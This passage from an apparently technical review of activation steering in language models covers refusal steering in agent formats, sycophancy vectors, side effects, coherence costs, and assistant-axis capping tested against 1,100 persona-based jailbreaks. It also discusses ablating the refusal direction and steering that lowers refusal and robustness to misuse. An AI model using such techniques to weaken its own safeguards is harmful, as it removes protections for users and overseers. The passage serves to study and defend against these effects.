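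In three of five combinations of model and behaviour, the midpoint was at a clearly lower strength in the agent. For raising refusal in Qwen2.5-7B, it was about 12 lower, with strength measured in multiples of a unit vector. This is a large shift, because Pinto's earlier test of the same behaviour in this model used a strength of 24. One smaller Qwen model showed no clear change.

Llama-3.1-8B needed between 0.8 and 1.3 units more strength to raise refusal in the agent than in chat. In the earlier test, at a strength of 4, the agent effect was 6 per cent of the chat effect. The small difference in required strength may explain that gap if refusal rises steeply with strength near 4. The Llama result is the least secure, because its interval includes zero when Pinto drops the strengths at which the two formats become hard to tell apart.

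The fitted plateaus agreed between chat and agent, but Pinto does not treat this as evidence that steering works equally well in both. When steering lowers refusal, the plateau is the lowest refusal rate it can reach, so it does not measure how much refusal there was to remove. The curves also differed in shape, so the shift at the midpoint may not hold for weaker or stronger effects.

In three model families, the part of the push that reached the later layers was about as large in the agent format as in chat (0.83 to 1.16 times). In Qwen2.5-7B, Pinto added the parts of the agent prompt one at a time, and the instructions for the thought-action-observation format accounted for nearly all the change in the ratio. The list of tools and the tools' replies had no measurable effect. The comparison is flawed because the chat prompt contained an instruction to comply that the agent prompt lacked,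 although removing it had no clear effect.

Ablation carried over from chat more evenly than addition did. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the refusal direction had a ratio of 0.93, compared with 1.50 for an addition matched to have the same effect in chat. Developers may therefore be able to reuse chat results more safely for ablation than for addition, though the evidence comes mostly from one model.

No one can yet predict which way a new model will move. Pinto's first predictor used the change in refusal without steering and failed on Yi-1.5-9B. A later forecast, based on measurements taken before generation, failed on the first new model family. So developers still have to repeat the strength sweep in the format they will deploy.

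When to apply steering may also depend on the model. Yap found that steering only while the agent generated text had no effect, and concluded that whether the agent asks or acts is determined while the model processes the prompt. Pinto copied a steered prompt state into an unsteered run of Qwen2.5-7B and found almost none of the steering effect, which suggests that steering has to continue during generation. The two studies steered different behaviours in models with different architectures. Most layers in Yap's model carry a running state forward, which could preserve the effect of steering applied during the prompt.

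### Sycophancy curves and random directions

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) included the random-direction control that the agent study lacked in *Playing Devil's Advocate*. They tested whether vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, could reduce sycophancy as effectively as a vector made for that purpose with contrastive activation addition (CAA). In each of 300 philosophy questions, the user stated an opinion and the model chose between two answers, one of which matched that opinion. Kelkar and colleagues measured the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities and how often the model preferred the matching answer.

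They scaled each vector to length 1 and chose its strength using half of the questions. The table shows changes on the other half, at strengths of 2,000 for Gemma 2 27B and 200 for Qwen 3 32B. For CAA, they used the same strengths with a negative sign, because its vector points towards sycophancy.

| Vector | Gemma, log ratio | Gemma, rate (points) | Qwen, log ratio | Qwen, rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
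| CAA | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Ten random vectors, average | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

On Gemma, the average curve for the three critical roles had separated from the random curve by the time the strength reached 1,000, and the gap was widest at 2,000. Qwen's curves were steeper. Sycophancy fell as the strength rose to 200, and some settings broke the model at 500. Steering towards agreeable roles such as Peacekeeper did not produce the opposite curve. On Gemma, it raised the log ratio by only 0.03 on average.

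The comparison with random vectors supports the Gemma result much more strongly than the Qwen one. On Gemma, the effects of all three roles were at least 2.5 standard deviations beyond the random average. On Qwen, the random effects varied so widely that the roles' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations away, and CAA did no better when compared with random vectors at its own strength. Much of the fall in Qwen's log ratio could come from disturbing the model in any direction.

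A vector's apparent effect also depends on the measure used. In Qwen, the Judge vector reduced the log ratio nearly as much as Skeptic did, but lowered the sycophancy rate by only 4.4 points. The vector made the model less confident in many agreeable answers without changing which answer it preferred.

### How excluding broken outputs changes a curve

As in the Claude audits, discarding broken outputs can change a measured rate. It can also make a rate that peaks and then falls as strength increases appear to rise steadily. Suppose 100 prompts at each strength give these results.

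| Strength | Readable outputs | Readable, with the behaviour | Rate among readable outputs | Rate among all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 80 | 48 | 60% | 48% |
| 3 | 20 | 16 | 80% | 16% |

Someone who chose the strength by the rate among readable outputs would pick 3, but at that strength the model is useless on most prompts. The readable outputs may also come from the prompts that steering affected least, in which case the 80 per cent rate is a poor estimate of steering's effect on a typical prompt.

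Excluding incoherent outputs can also create a shift between two curves. When Pinto raised refusal in OLMo-2-7B at a strength of 43, none of the 200 chat outputs was coherent, so the chat curve has no point at that strength. Two agent outputs were coherent, which left a point on the agent curve. The software could not calculate that point's uncertainty and assigned it the smallest allowed value, which gave the point the greatest weight in the fit. Pinto treats the resulting shift as an artefact and excludes this case from the conclusions.

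Kelkar and colleagues leave a setting out of their curves if they consider it degraded, meaning that the sycophancy rate has fallen to about 50 per cent and the log ratio is close to the average for random vectors. But a model that ignored the user's opinion would also agree with it about half the time, so a vector that successfully reduces sycophancy can meet the first condition. On Gemma, CAA and the three critical roles all lowered the rate from 59.7 per cent to between 50 and 51, and they stayed in the curves only because they did not meet the second condition. If a vector worked at moderate strength and lost its effect at a higher one, this rule could remove the decline from the curve.

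Some exclusions were clearly justified, such as that of the Pacifist vector at a strength of 500, which made Qwen repeat "the truth that is the truth". A safer rule would detect such failures without using the behaviour under study. For two-choice questions, researchers could check the total probability the model still gives the two answers, as Xu and colleagues did with their utility measure. For longer outputs, they could plot the share of readable text at each strength alongside the rate of the behaviour among all outputs.

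Yap kept every run and used the share of runs without a tool call as a sign of breakdown. This avoids the missing data, but it counts a sensible answer written without tools as a failure. Since the unsteered agent made no tool call in 38 per cent of scenarios, someone would have to read those runs to tell how many were broken.

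## What else changes when one direction is pushed

In the agent experiments, researchers mostly counted the behaviour they were steering and checked whether the output still worked. Steering can also change behaviours that nobody is counting, partly because concept directions overlap and partly because adding a vector makes an activation longer as well as turning it towards the concept.

Overlap follows from the formula for a reading. If w is another concept's direction, adding αv changes the reading along w too:

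w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

Both vectors have length 1, so w·v is the cosine of the angle between them. If the cosine is 0.3, a strength of 10 raises the reading along v by 10 and the reading along w by 3. If the directions for cheerfulness and flattery overlapped this much, making a model more cheerful would probably also make it more flattering. A researcher could remove the overlapping part of v, but later layers might still respond to the edited vector in ways that affect flattery. Yap's five trait vectors were nearly at right angles to one another, yet steering with each one made the agent ask fewer questions.

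### Why equal pushes turn an activation by unequal amounts

Suppose an activation has length 10 and is at right angles to v, so its reading is zero. Adding αv gives a right-angled triangle with shorter sides of 10 and α, so the activation's new length is √(100 + α²) and it turns by arctan(α/10).

| Strength α | Reading | Length | Angle turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0° |
| 5 | 5 | 11.2 | 27° |
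| 10 | 10 | 14.1 | 45° |
| 15 | 15 | 18.0 | 56° |
| 20 | 20 | 22.4 | 63° |

Each push of 5 raises the reading by the same amount, but as α increases, each push turns the activation less and lengthens it more. The first turns it by 27 degrees and adds 1.2 to its length, while the last turns it by only 7 degrees and adds more than 4.

How far a push turns an activation also depends on the activation's starting length. A push of 5 turns an activation of length 5 by 45 degrees and one of length 20 by 14 degrees. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured activation lengths at the last token of prompts from ten kinds of text. The standard deviation was between 4 and 15 per cent of the mean in Llama and Qwen models, and between 17 and 88 per cent in a Gemma model. A fixed strength therefore turns some of the Gemma model's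 activations much further than others.

### What angle and length each do

Aparin and Gaintseva tested seven models: four from the Llama family, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, two from Qwen and one from Gemma. They used differences of means as the concept directions for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment, with two datasets for sentiment, and steered one layer three-quarters of the way through each model. They measured the angle between an activation and the concept direction by its cosine, which is the reading divided by the activation's length.

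They first checked whether the models represent these concepts in the direction or the length of their activations. They trained one classifier on whole activations, another on activations scaled to length 1, and a third on length alone. For sentiment in the 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model, the three were right 92.5, 92.4 and 53.4 per cent of the time. Across all models and concepts, the length-only classifier scored between 45 and 58 per cent, close to guessing. Direction therefore carries nearly all the information about these concepts.

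To vary length while holding angle fixed, they split each activation into its component along v and the rest. They then rebuilt it with a chosen cosine γ and multiplied its original length r by a factor β:

h becomes βr(γv + √(1 − γ²)u)

Here u is the unit vector along the rest of the activation. At β = 1, the activation turns without changing length. If it started at right angles to v, reaching a cosine of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 with v requires a turn of 6, 17, 30 or 44 degrees.

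The table shows average results. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss on ordinary text, is divided by its value without steering. The task change is in percentage points, on measures such as the share of replies with positive sentiment.

| Cosine γ | Perplexity ratio, β = 0.9 | Perplexity ratio, β = 1.0 | Perplexity ratio, β = 1.2 | Task change, β = 1.0 | Task change, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
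| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At a cosine of 0.7, making the activation 20 per cent longer cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8, while the task score changed by little more than a point. Aparin and Gaintseva therefore argue that steering needs two settings, an angle that controls the concept and a length that keeps the text stable. A single α changes both, so two methods can express a concept equally strongly but damage the text by different amounts.

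The results support setting angle and length separately, but they don't show that each controls a separate outcome. Angle affected perplexity far more than length did. At β = 1, raising the cosine from 0.3 to 0.5 improved the task score by less than a point but multiplied perplexity by almost five. Raising it further to 0.7 made the task score worse, and even the best length tested at that angle left perplexity at more than 80 times its normal value. Rotating the activation less would help a developer much more than adjusting its length afterwards.

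Addition has an advantage over turning at constant length because it leaves the part of the activation at right angles to v intact. Turning an activation to a cosine of 0.7 shrinks that part to 71 per cent of its original size, whereas addition reaches the same cosine by making the whole activation 1.4 times as long. When Aparin and Gaintseva chose α separately for each token to reach the same cosine, addition usually gave much lower perplexity than turning at strong settings. It also preserved more accuracy on MMLU.

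One proposed explanation for why a longer activation may help is that it has more capacity for information other than the steered concept. Normalisation complicates this explanation, because the next layer receives the same vector whatever length β gives the activation. Length can matter only when the model adds the later layers' outputs to the activation, because a longer activation then changes direction less. Extra length may therefore help by limiting the influence of layers responding to an unusual input.

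When the researchers pushed every token's activation with the same strength, restoring the original lengths afterwards made little difference to perplexity or task scores, which weakens the case for a separate length setting. The paper does not reconcile this with the large effect of length in the other experiments. The difference may arise because the first token of a text has an exceptionally long activation in Llama and Qwen models. A fixed push barely turns that activation, whereas a method that sets every token's cosine turns it as far as the rest.

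Steering can disturb more of the activation than the cosine and length capture. When the researchers held both constant and turned the rest of the activation by about 11 degrees, perplexity rose by 22 or 23 per cent on average. The rise was 32 to 43 per cent along directions in which activations normally vary most, though this range comes from only two test cases. The damage seems to depend on what other information the edit displaces.

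### Measuring side effects across 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering one behaviour changes others and then tried to predict those changes without steering. They studied 67 behaviours, such as giving examples, asking for clarification and refusing borderline requests, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They could reliably steer 52 of the behaviours in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. For each of these, they measured how steering it affected all 67.

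For each steered behaviour, the model answered 96 prompts four times at each of five strengths. A judge model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers fitted a straight line to the scores and measured the effect as the total change over the range of strengths. They used only strengths at which perplexity rose by no more than 20 per cent and the text did not become repetitive, so any side effects occurred while the output still looked normal.

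Between 33 and 50 per cent of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions moved scores by about 0.007 points in a small control. Steering tended to make answers either more elaborate, with more examples and unrequested suggestions, or terser, and this pattern accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation.

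Changes in activation length can hardly explain the side effects in the Gemma models. The strongest push there was a tenth of a typical activation's length, which turns an activation at right angles to v by 6 degrees and lengthens it by 0.5 per cent. In Qwen, the strongest push was 0.8 of a typical length, which would turn such an activation by 39 degrees and lengthen it by 28 per cent, so the change in length could matter more there.

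The cosine between two behaviours' directions at the steered layer doesn't explain much either. It accounted for at most 19 per cent of the variation in side effects on pairs held out of the fit, and the best of several adjusted versions accounted for 23 per cent. This is partly because cosine is symmetric, while side effects often were not. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 per cent had effects with opposite signs. A low cosine with the refusal direction was also no evidence that steering would leave refusal unchanged, although some developers use it as a safety check.

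### Forecasting them before steering

The forecasting method takes account of what happens between the steered layer and a later one. Ong and colleagues first collected between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers per model. From these they trained a linear probe r for each behaviour, which estimates its score from activations at the later layer. They also fitted a matrix W that predicts those later activations from the activations at the steered layer. The forecast for steering along v is then

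predicted effect = (Wv)·r

The matrix carries the push forward, and the probe measures how much of it points towards the other behaviour. The forecast uses a direction for the steered behaviour and a probe for the affected one, so it can differ when the two behaviours swap roles.

To test the method, the researchers held out one behaviour at a time and compared the method's forecasts with the measured effects. They used only behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. The baselines included the plain cosine and the average effect that steering other behaviours had on a given behaviour. The table gives the main results. An effect counts as large if its measured size is in the top tenth.

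| Test | Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with measured effects | Forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| | Cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Large effects among the top five predictions | Forecast | 25% | 34% | 26% |
| | Average for that behaviour | 54% | 44% | 42% |
| Correct sign among the top tenth of predictions | Forecast | 68% | 78% | 71% |
| | Cosine | 66% | 75% | 67% |

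The size of a side effect depended mainly on which behaviour it affected. Some behaviours, such as giving examples, changed easily no matter what the researchers steered. The average effect on each behaviour therefore identified large side effects better than the forecast did. But calculating that average requires results from earlier steering, which a developer starting with an unsteered model doesn't have. The paper's claim that side effects are largely predictable in advance is too strong when applied to their size.

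The sign was easier to forecast. Always guessing the more common sign was right only 50 to 58 per cent of the time. The forecast beat the cosine by 1 to 4 points, which could be due to chance. Its clearer advantage is that it can be used for more behaviours, because it needs only a probe for the affected behaviour, while the cosine needs a working steering direction.

Among predictions in the top tenth where the effect was in fact large, 90 to 97 per cent had the right sign, but the top tenth covered only 18 to 23 per cent of all large effects. A developer can use the method to choose which behaviours to test first, but not to conclude that a vector is safe.

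The straight-line measure can also miss a behaviour that increases when researchers push in either direction, as arousal did in the earlier valence experiments, because the fitted slope may be close to zero. And the scores depend on the judge model. It met the researchers' standard for agreement with a human rater on only 4 of the 15 behaviours they checked, and the rater was one of the authors.

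### What steering costs in accuracy and coherence

Steering can change a model's general ability by much more than a quarter of a point. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that turns a description of a behaviour into a set of sparse autoencoder features and values. They asked two Llama models to reason through 171 MMLU questions while showing one of 14 behaviours, such as humour, formality or empathy. Another model scored each answer for the behaviour and for coherence, on scales up to 5.

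| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | None | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64% |
| | Prompt | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46% |
| | Both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 53% |
| Llama 70B | None | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86% |
| | Prompt | 3.1 | 4.9 | 87% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73% |
| | Both | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79% |

Steering towards an educational style reduced the smaller model's accuracy to 24.7 per cent, about what guessing would score on four-choice questions. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting offers the best balance. Their comparison makes prompting look a little better than it is, because the prompts hardly changed the larger model's behaviour score. In the smaller model, combining prompting with Auto Steer produced more of the behaviour than Auto Steer alone and reduced accuracy less, so a stronger effect doesn't necessarily mean a greater loss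 of accuracy.

The study used only Auto Steer's default strength. A weaker setting might have kept most of the behaviour with much smaller side effects, and the default may suit the larger model better than the smaller one. The results are a reason for caution when using the tool as supplied, but they don't show how the side effects grow with strength.

Less coherent answers were also less accurate, with a correlation of about 0.30 between coherence and accuracy across individual answers in both models. Answers with a coherence score near 1 were right 30 to 35 per cent of the time, compared with 70 to 90 per cent for those with a score of 5. Sprejer and colleagues take this as evidence that steering strong enough to make text incoherent also destroys the reasoning behind it.

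Steering caused both losses, since the models answered the same questions with and without it. But the correlation doesn't show that one loss caused the other. Steering might damage writing and factual knowledge separately, and harder questions might lead to both muddled reasoning and wrong answers even in an unsteered model. The scoring rule also creates part of the correlation, because answers without the required tag counted as wrong, and missing tags were strongly associated with incoherent text.

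Researchers could test this by asking the steered model for only the letter of its answer. If accuracy fell just as far, incoherent written reasoning could not be the cause. Aparin and Gaintseva did something similar, scoring MMLU from the probabilities of the answer options, with no written reasoning. Accuracy still fell substantially when they rotated activations far towards a concept without changing their length. Strong steering can therefore damage a model's answers without first garbling its text, though Aparin and Gaintseva used a different method and different concepts.

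### Can steering keep text coherent?

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports a more favourable result. The researchers instructed Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered them back towards honesty or compassion. They compared uniform addition with two methods that edit only the tokens whose reading is below a threshold. At the best layers in Llama, all three methods restored much of the lost honesty and compassion, with coherence scores of about 87 to 95 out of 100.

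These high scores are partly due to how the researchers chose the settings. They tried many layers and strengths, then picked the combination that most increased honesty or compassion while keeping at least 90 per cent of normal coherence. This shows that usable settings exist, which the Auto Steer study could not test with a single default, but not that a typical setting would preserve coherence.

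Longer conversations were a fairer test, because the researchers had chosen the settings using single replies. In five-turn conversations about honesty, all three methods kept the text coherent. In ten-turn conversations about compassion, coherence declined under uniform addition but not under the two threshold methods. Uniform addition also caused the most repetition of whole sentences and short phrases. The coherence judge scored fluency, structure and grammar, so a well-written reply could score highly even if it repeated earlier ones.

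Uniform addition reduced the model's abilities even at settings that met the coherence requirement, lowering scores on MMLU and on two tests of open-ended answers. One of the threshold methods also reduced Llama's abilities when steering it towards honesty. Many tokens in ordinary prompts had readings near or below the method's threshold, so it changed them unnecessarily.

Coherence and ability tests can miss a serious side effect of steering, even when used together. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé found that models steered to refuse fewer harmless requests largely passed ordinary checks but became less robust to misuse.

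## Intervening only when a reading leaves its normal range

Some of the damage described so far came from pushing tokens that didn't need it. A constant strength also means every prompt gets the same push, which can help on one prompt and backfire on another.

### Why one strength does not suit every prompt

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured the effect of steering question by question. The experiments used contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 7B Chat, with 36 sets of two-choice questions. Each set covered one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each behaviour, Braun built a vector from 250 pairs of examples, added it at layer 13 with a multiplier of 1, and tested it on 500 other questions. The effect on a question was

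effect = logit gap with steering − logit gap without steering

where the logit gap is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. Braun calls a question anti-steerable if the effect is negative, meaning that a push towards the behaviour moved the model away from it. An average can hide such cases. If steering shifts 70 questions by +2 and 30 by −1, the average effect is +1.1, although steering backfired on nearly a third of the questions.

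Tan and colleagues had already found in 2024 that a significant portion of questions were anti-steerable. Part of the cause was that models favour certain answers, such as "A" or "Yes", whatever the question. Braun looked for other causes in the activations and found two properties that predicted how well a behaviour could be steered. One was agreement between the example pairs. When the differences within pairs pointed in similar directions, steering had larger effects and fewer questions were anti-steerable. The other was how well the readings separated examples with the behaviour from examples without it:

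d′ = difference between the two average readings / typical standard deviation within each group

Suppose casual text has an average formality reading of 1 and formal text an average of 3. If the standard deviation is 0.5 in both groups, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1, and about one casual token in six already has a reading above 3. Adding 2 to every casual token's reading would raise the casual average to the formal level, but it would also raise that sixth above 5.

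More examples would not have helped much, because for most behaviours a vector from 100 pairs already had a cosine similarity of more than 0.9 with one from 500 pairs. Braun concludes that a single direction is a poor approximation of some behaviours, but also raises the possibility that prompts need different strengths. Adjusting the strength can fix the second problem but not the first, because it changes the size of the push and not its direction.

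The same strength can also have opposite effects in different models. Vogels and colleagues tested constant addition on multiple-choice questions about hallucination. At a strength of 1, it achieved 55 per cent of the possible improvement in Gemma 2 2B, but in Qwen2.5 7B it reduced the share of desired answers by 38 per cent of its starting value.

### A direction for the usual assistant

Chat models normally present themselves as a helpful assistant, but they can play other characters and sometimes slip into one during a conversation. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction that tracks this change. They instructed three open models to act as each of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost. Each model gave 1,200 responses per character, answering 240 questions under five versions of the character's instructions. The models also answered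 the questions as themselves.

The Assistant Axis is the average activation over a model's ordinary responses minus the average over its fully role-played ones, so a high reading means the model is close to its usual assistant persona.

To see when readings fell, Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Readings stayed within the assistant's range during coding and writing tasks, but fell much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the next reading, but only 10 per cent of the variation in the change since the previous reply. The reading depended mainly on what the user had just written, so a push that suits one turn may be wrong for the next.

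Harmful answers were also more likely after low readings. The researchers gave Qwen 3 32B and the other models a character to play in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The reading after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers, with a magnitude of 0.39 to 0.52. The relation was loose because the character mattered too. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Readings near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, which is a reason to correct only low readings.

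### How activation capping works

The correction that Lu and colleagues propose, activation capping, sets a floor τ for the reading:

h becomes h − min(v·h − τ, 0)v

If the reading v·h is above the floor τ, the minimum is zero and the activation doesn't change. If the reading is below the floor, the rule adds the shortfall. With v scaled to length 1, the new reading is the larger of the old reading and τ. The table compares a floor of 2 with two operations from earlier sections.

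| Reading before | Adding 1.5 | Affine edit to 2 | Floor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.8 | 3.3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2 | 3 |

Addition raises the lowest reading to the floor but also pushes the other two well past it. The affine edit lowers a reading that was already acceptable. Capping leaves that reading alone and raises the other two only to the floor, by 1.5 for the first token and 0.2 for the second. It acts only on readings below the floor, and its correction shrinks to zero as a reading approaches the floor, so nearly equal readings get nearly equal corrections. Replacing the minimum in the formula with a maximum turns the floor into a ceiling, which would suit a concept such as sycophancy.

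To choose the floor, Lu and colleagues examined readings from 912,000 generated responses in which the models acted as themselves or as other characters. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these readings, and the 25th gave the best trade-off between reducing harm and preserving ability.

They add that the average reading of ordinary assistant responses lies near the same percentile. This is surprising because the axis points from role-play towards ordinary responses, so those responses should have some of the highest readings. Perhaps the models often kept their usual persona despite the instructions. But a floor close to the assistant's average would be inside its normal range rather than at the edge. If readings are spread evenly around that average, about half of ordinary responses would fall below the floor, and capping would edit them too.

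Capping also had to act at several layers at once to be useful. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, with a separate axis for each layer. This is probably because a floor guarantees a minimum reading only at the layer where it acts. If capping raises a reading from 0.5 to 2 and the next layer's output lowers it by 1, the reading falls to 1 unless that layer also has a floor.

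The effects of capping at several layers do not necessarily add up as those of repeated addition do. If the direction stays similar from layer to layer, adding 1.5 at each of eight layers adds 12 in total, while a floor restores only what the reading has lost since the previous layer. Capping is therefore a simple form of feedback, but unlike the controllers in the next section, it keeps no record of past errors.

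### Effects on harmful answers and ability

Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Each combined a harmful request with an instruction to adopt a persona likely to comply with it. Without steering, they succeeded 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of the time across the three models. The same requests without a persona produced harmful answers at most 4.5 per cent of the time.

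Capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent in Qwen and Llama, the two models it was tested on. If the rate without capping was within the range above, roughly 26 to 35 per cent of the jailbreaks still worked.

The researchers measured ability with four benchmarks, covering instruction following, general knowledge, school maths and emotional intelligence. They included emotional intelligence because they suspected that capping might weaken a model's softer skills. The best settings caused no overall loss of ability, and some settings slightly improved some scores. This result matters more if capping does edit a large share of ordinary activations.

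The result may look somewhat better than it would in new cases, because Lu and colleagues chose the floor, the number of layers and their depth by their results on these same tests. In choosing, they summed the changes across benchmarks, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. A stronger test would apply the chosen settings to new jailbreaks and new ability tests, and compare them with plain addition adjusted to prevent the same amount of harm. This would show how much of the benefit comes from leaving high readings alone.

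The settings were also tried on longer conversations. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that family members were worried. The unsteered model encouraged the belief, while the capped model gave more measured answers. In another, unsteered Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, its reply acknowledged the distress and suggested contact with other people. These replays kept the user's messages fixed, so they don't show how the conversations would have developed if the user had responded to the new answers.

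### When the reading recovers but the behaviour does not

Capping works only if restoring the reading also restores the behaviour. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, found a case where it did not. They studied whether models keep their usual assistant manner during long coding sessions. At different points in a recorded session, they asked an unrelated question, such as what the model's favourite programming language was. A model would typically say that it had no preferences in a fresh chat, but might choose Python after a long session.

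A judge model scored the answers from 0 (the model had dropped the assistant's manner) to 3 (the model had kept it fully). For 17 of 23 models, the average score was at least 0.3 points lower after real coding work than after filler text of the same length.

Ding and colleagues then steered Qwen 3 32B along the axis that Lu and colleagues had published. They measured how far the reading had fallen compared with a fresh chat, and used this gap g as the unit of strength:

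h becomes h + αgv

They applied this at layer 32, at every token during generation, with the strength α set to 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. A strength of 1 should close the gap, and 1.5 should overshoot the fresh-chat reading by half the gap. The reading rose smoothly as intended, but the judge's score fell by 0.24 when it should have risen. The rank correlation between reading and score was −0.80.

That negative correlation is weak evidence that steering made the behaviour worse. If it was calculated across the four strengths, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur in a third of random orderings. Ding and colleagues also did not check fluency separately, so garbled text could have lowered the score. The failure to recover is more informative, because closing the gap should have brought back the assistant's manner if this reading alone controlled the behaviour.

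The result doesn't show that capping would fail, because Ding and colleagues tested addition. They also steered only one middle layer, the 32nd, whereas Lu and colleagues had to cap eight later layers in the same model. Later layers could have undone the correction before it affected the answer. Constant addition also moved tokens whose readings were already normal. A model denying that it has a favourite language is also a different behaviour from refusing a harmful request, and the axis may influence one more than the other.

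Even so, the test shows the risk of using a reading as the only target. A conversation can make a reading and a behaviour decline together even when the reading does not cause the behaviour. Restoring the reading then leaves the cause of the behaviour's decline in place. Capping could fail in the same way, since its formula guarantees only the value of the reading.

A direct test would cap layers 46 to 53 during the same coding sessions, check the fluency of the answers, and measure both the reading at later layers and the judged behaviour. It could also include the text reminder that Ding and colleagues tried. In an exchange of about 78 tokens, they told the model that it is an AI assistant without preferences and showed it a short command as an example. This restored high scores in nearly all the models, but they did not measure whether it changed the reading. If the behaviour recovered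 while the reading stayed low, the axis would be the wrong target for this kind of drift.

### Gates that decide when to steer

A rule can also use one direction to decide whether to steer and another to steer with. Conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2025, works this way. In the account that Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, give of it, the method compares an activation with a direction c for the condition, such as a harmful request, and intervenes only if their cosine exceeds a threshold. With addition as the intervention, the rule is

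h becomes h + αv if cos(h, c) > τ; otherwise h stays the same

Gating protects unrelated prompts, but it applies the same push however far a reading is below the threshold. Suppose a gate adds 1.5 to any reading below 2. It raises a reading of 1.8 to 3.3, which is higher than a reading of 3 that it leaves unchanged. Near the threshold, a small measurement error can turn the full push on or off. Capping avoids this jump because it changes readings just below the floor only slightly.

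Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues replace the switch with a predicted strength. Their method, DSAS, trains a simple classifier at each layer to estimate the probability g that an activation comes from unwanted text. When the underlying method is addition, the rule becomes

h becomes h + g(h)αv, where g(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ·h + b)))

Training sets the weights θ and the constant b. If α is 8, a token with a probability of 0.9 gets a push of 7.2, and a token with a probability of 0.05 gets 0.4. For toxicity, the classifier learned from only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. The researchers averaged the activations over each sentence because it is often unclear which words make a sentence toxic.

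They compared several methods by the toxicity of the text that three models generated from test prompts. For each method, they chose the setting that gave the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by at most 5 per cent and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3 per cent. The table also includes MERA, the probe-based method by Hedström and colleagues described in the first section.

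| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Constant addition | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| MERA | 13.2% | 4.6% | 15.3% |
| Addition with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

CAST beat constant addition in both Qwen models but did much worse than it in Gemma, so a gate does not always help. DSAS beat constant addition in all three models. DSAS's developers made this comparison, running the competing methods themselves, and tested only one behaviour in fairly small models.

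One limitation of the DSAS gate, which doesn't show in the average scores, is that it estimates how likely text is to be unwanted rather than how large a correction the text needs. Once the classifier is nearly certain, the gate pushes a mildly toxic token almost as hard as an extremely toxic one. If the classifier cannot tell wanted text from unwanted text, its estimates stay near 0.5 and the method steers everything at about half strength.

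In an experiment by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, gating limited the damage from steering to the prompts where the gate opened. They steered a model away from bananas, a harmless stand-in for toxic content, and gave it the opening of a story about an old man in a forest. With constant addition, the model continued with a remark about programming. With DSAS, it continued the story sensibly even at twice the strength. When the prompt was about a monkey eating bananas, the model with DSAS avoided mentioning bananas but produced nonsense about computer files.

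### Limiting how far an activation can move

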